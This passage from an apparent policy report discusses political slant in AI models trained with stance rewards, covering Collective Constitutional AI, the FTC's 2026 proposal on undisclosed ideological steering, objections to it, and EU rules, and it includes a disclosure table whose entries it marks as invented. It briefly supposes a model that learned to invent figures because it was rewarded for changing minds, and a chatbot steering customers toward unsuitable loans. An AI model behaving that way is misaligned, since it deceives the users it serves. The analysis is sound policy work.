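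Users also need alternatives to choose from. The default answers of several leading chatbots please liberals more than conservatives, so a conservative who reads an honest notice on each of them learns about the slant but still has few options. Switching can also mean giving up years of stored conversations. Anyone with some technical skill can download an open model and retrain it cheaply, as *PoliTune* showed, but most people won't.

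Disclosure is still useful, even though it is not the same as consent. Journalists, competitors and regulators read notices that users ignore, and a company that has to publish its political reward signal may decide not to use one.

### Every model leans somewhere

A common reply to worries about slanted models is that no unslanted model exists. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, give the technical reason in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026). After its first training, a model imitates patterns in text and is bad at many useful tasks. To turn it into an assistant, developers have to decide which answers to prefer, and those decisions reflect values. On this view, people should ask who chose a model's slant, because asking whether it has one is pointless.

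No model is perfectly neutral, but that does not make all slants equivalent. A deliberate slant differs from an accidental one, as a referee who has taken money from a team differs from one who misjudges a few fouls. Slants also differ in size, and a developer can measure and reduce one without eliminating it. Some arise without anyone choosing them. Fulay and colleagues' reward models leaned left although the researchers had trained them only to prefer true statements. A developer who discovers such a slant and leaves it alone is from then on choosing to keep it, and users have as much reason to know about it as about a deliberate one.

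A company could let users choose a model's political lean with a slider, much like the coefficient λ in Gaebler and colleagues' experiment. A user who moved the slider would be giving real consent, provided the setting worked as described. But this would do nothing for other people in the same electorate, and many users would probably pick the views they already hold. If the company chooses instead, users get one policy they can examine but have no say in it. If the government chooses, it is accountable to voters, but the party in power would set the political slant of everybody's assistant, which is dangerous for the opposition.

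### Asking the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes another approach. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on one another's statements and adding new ones. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

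Polis sorts voters into groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers favored statements with high agreement in every group. They scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. If 95% of one group and 30% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.29. A statement that 60% of each group supports scores 0.36 and ranks higher, though its average support is slightly lower.

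The researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between two answers. They then trained one small model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's. The two sets shared about half of their ideas. The public's rules put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on them showed less social bias than the other model on a standard test covering nine categories, such as age and religion, and was about as good at language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights from the public's rules to the rules for Claude 3.

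For a stance reward, though, the most relevant result is that the two models had similar political leanings. This is unsurprising, because the selection rule keeps statements that both groups accept and so drops those that divide left from right. For instance, participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, and the public's rules don't include such statements. The process can find agreement that an AI should be impartial, but it can't determine how much weight to give each side's arguments about a carbon tax.

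The company also kept most of the power. The researchers decided which statements were off topic, where to set the cutoff, and how to turn "the AI should" statements into a form they could use for training. One thousand Americans can't consent on behalf of users in India, or even of other Americans, who never elected them. The participants agreed to a process without knowing what the finished model would write. The process still has a better claim to public backing than a rubric written by a few employees. A company could repeat it in other countries and let participants test the trained model before approving it.

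### The FTC's proposal

The most direct legal move against hidden political rewards in the United States was a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed on July 1, 2026. It would treat undisclosed ideological steering of AI systems as potentially deceptive. The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish it for comment (FTC, 2026). The proposal is based on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions.

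Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) sets out the reasoning. AI companies have told the public, explicitly or by implication, that their systems try to achieve what users ask for, faithfully and accurately, so consumers reasonably expect this. A company that trains its system toward some other goal without telling them may be deceiving them, even if they never asked for accuracy. TechFreedom (2026) quotes the FTC describing truth and accuracy as "in many cases implicit objectives" of a request.

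The FTC's main example of deception is a company that secretly trains a model to distort answers to factual questions in order to correct what its developers see as historical injustices. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the FTC also has in mind companies that change outputs under political or public pressure, or to avoid liability under state law. Errors caused by a model's technical limits, such as an invented court case, are not deceptive on their own, though understating how often they happen might be.

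A company that advertises its assistant as accurate but secretly rewards answers that favor a carbon tax is doing the kind of steering the FTC describes in its proposal. If the lean came from a critic's unnoticed bias, it probably falls outside the proposal because it was not a deliberate design choice. But if the company then notices the lean and adds a peaked reward to remove it, it is deliberately steering the model toward a midpoint that somebody chose, and it is unclear whether users expect that. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) notes that the proposal has no precise line between routine safety training and prohibited steering.

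Arnold & Porter warns that companies that fine-tune someone else's model could also be liable, even though they can't control many features of the underlying system. A bank that adds a cheerfulness reward to a purchased chatbot has to consider this risk too. Undisclosed goals can be commercial as well as political, and a chatbot that sounds delighted about an unsuitable loan puts the bank's interests ahead of the customer's.

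A company can avoid liability by telling people the truth about its model's aims. The FTC wants the notice to be prominent enough to change what people expect, so a line in the terms of service isn't enough, and neither is a single notice that later marketing overshadows. The more the model differs from what people would otherwise assume, the more prominent and lasting the notice has to be. The proposal doesn't settle how often to repeat the notice or how to explain a model's technical behavior without overwhelming people.

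The proposal is also part of a dispute with the states. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies to state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The FTC uses the example of Colorado's law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, arguing that a developer might quietly distort accurate outputs to avoid liability for discrimination. It also argues that obeying a state law would be no defense and that federal law overrides any state law that requires deception. No court has ruled on that theory.

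### Objections from several sides

The FTC received more than 300 comments, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. One supporter, the conservative group America First Legal, argued that a reasonable consumer would not expect a model advertised as useful and reliable to favor liberal positions. Many critics feared that this administration and later ones could use the policy to push AI systems toward their own politics.

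Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the policy would make the FTC a judge of which statements are accurate enough, a role the First Amendment does not allow. They compare it to an agency requiring any newspaper that puts ideology ahead of accuracy to change its editing or print a prominent warning. They also object to requiring disclosure. The government can sometimes require a business to state plain facts about a product, but they argue that a notice that a company has placed ideology above accuracy would be a confession of belief that the company might dispute.

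They also raise a simpler objection in their comments, which is that the FTC offers no survey or complaint data to show what consumers expect. It does quote advertisements, but they promise different things. xAI advertises Grok as a truth-seeking companion with unfiltered answers, and Anthropic advertises Claude as safe, accurate and secure. People who choose between them may well know that the companies have different values. The agency could settle much of this by asking a representative sample of users what they think their assistant is trying to do.

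In *Comments of Free Press*, Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026) argue on behalf of the media advocacy group that the FTC's proposal is viewpoint discrimination, because its example of distortion is a correction for historical injustice. They say that AI systems absorb bias from their data, and that correcting it can be necessary to obey civil rights law. They also argue that the proposal's vague terms would let the agency pick its targets, and that small companies would be least able to resist. They say Grok favors its owner's opinions but that the FTC shouldn't police its ideology either, which makes their position more consistent than a complaint about one party's preferences. CyberScoop notes that the proposal cites Anthropic more than half a dozen times but doesn't mention Elon Musk's public interventions in Grok's answers.

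R Street agrees with the FTC that a patchwork of state AI laws is a problem, but Purnell and Thierer see a basic difference between a state forcing an ideology on a company and a company choosing one for its own product. They argue that to enforce the policy, officials would have to compare each company's stated ideology and source code with what its model writes, and so decide whether the company had described its own politics properly. The source code would reveal little, since a trained slant is in the model's weights. The reward and the judge's instructions would be more informative, but demanding them would be at least as intrusive.

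Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF criticize the FTC in their comments but accept that it can act against false claims about what a product does. If a company advertised an assistant as politically neutral while rewarding it for favoring a party, existing deception law would probably be enough. The new and doubtful idea is that a company implicitly guarantees something about its product's politics just by calling the product helpful. EFF adds that even the FTC admits the exact line for bias may be hard to draw.

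The FTC accepted comments on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) until July 31 and appears not to have issued a final version by early December. A final version would set out for companies how the FTC interprets Section 5, but it would not be binding law, and the agency would still have to persuade a court.

### Federal purchases and European rules

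The US government has more freedom when it is the customer. The July 2025 order on federal AI purchases requires language models to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights where they can. The order describes concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias as distortions, so its idea of neutrality is itself disputed. Even so, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF concede that the order may well be lawful for the government's own purchases. It could also affect the models other customers use, because a company may not want to train a separate model for federal agencies.

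European law regulates manipulation and political advertising but has no general requirement of neutrality. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, purposely manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A slight lean in what an assistant emphasizes would rarely meet these conditions. A model that had learned to invent figures because it was rewarded for changing minds would come closer, but a regulator would still have to show that shifting each person's opinion by a few points met the harm condition.

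The Act also classes systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them. A system's intended purpose depends largely on how its provider describes it, so the duties might not apply to a general assistant with an unadvertised political lean.

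The EU's rules on political advertising, in full force since October 2025, come closest to requiring real consent. A political ad must carry a label that names its sponsor and the vote or law it concerns. Anyone who uses personal data to target political ads online needs each person's explicit, separate consent, and may not use profiles based on sensitive data such as political opinions. If a party paid an AI company to make its assistant favor the party's tax plan, the assistant's answers would plausibly count as advertising. It is less clear whether the rules cover a company that trains its assistant to favor the company's own opinions.

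### What a useful disclosure would contain

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF prefer factual disclosures, such as a model's training data sources, test results and system prompt. Because the system prompt already exists, publishing it doesn't force a company to characterize its own beliefs. In a 2026 study the groups cite, 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts. But a stance reward changes the model's weights, so a company could train a model to favor one party and still publish an even-handed system prompt that doesn't reveal the slant.

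A disclosure for such a model therefore has to describe the training and its measured results. The entries below are invented.

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| What the reward favored | Answers about taxes that support lower rates |
| Who chose this | The company's owner |
| What produced the score | A language model with 12 criteria, published with their weights |
| Whose ratings it relied on | 900 paid Americans, half of them conservative, who knew the purpose |
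| Slant on neutral tax questions, from −3 (left) to +3 (right) | −0.2 before training, +0.9 after |
| Slant on abortion, which training did not cover | −0.3 before, +0.1 after |
| False claims in political answers | 4% before, 6% after |
| Refusals | 2% of left-wing requests, 1% of right-wing ones |
| Version and date of the tests | Version 3.1, November 2026 |

The disclosure includes the abortion row because a lean trained on some topics can spread to others, as it did in Gaebler and colleagues' models. Readers need the figures from before training to tell how much of the slant the company added. The slant ratings should come from an independent test, with separate results for liberal and conservative users. If the company also rewarded the model for changing people's opinions, it should say so and give the size of the effect, since a list of stances would not reveal that.

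Most of these rows apply even to a model trained without a stance reward. A company that has never trained a model for political stance can still report how its model leans, without addressing whether the lean was intentional.

Few users would read the table, so the assistant also needs a short notice where people will see it, such as *This assistant is trained to favor lower taxes*. The notice should link to the details and include a way to turn the lean off. Users would soon stop noticing it if it appeared on every answer. Showing it at the start of a conversation about taxes, and again after an update changes the lean, would probably work better.

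Companies may object that publishing a rubric helps competitors and shows people how to exploit the model. They could instead give outside testers the full reward under a confidentiality agreement and publish the measured results. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) advises companies to check whether their public statements about accuracy match the objectives their models optimize. Testers with access to the reward could make the same comparison, but they would need to be free to report a mismatch.

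Even a well-designed notice reaches only the person using the assistant. If a teacher asks the assistant for a one-page summary of the tax debate and hands out copies, the students read a slanted summary without seeing the notice.
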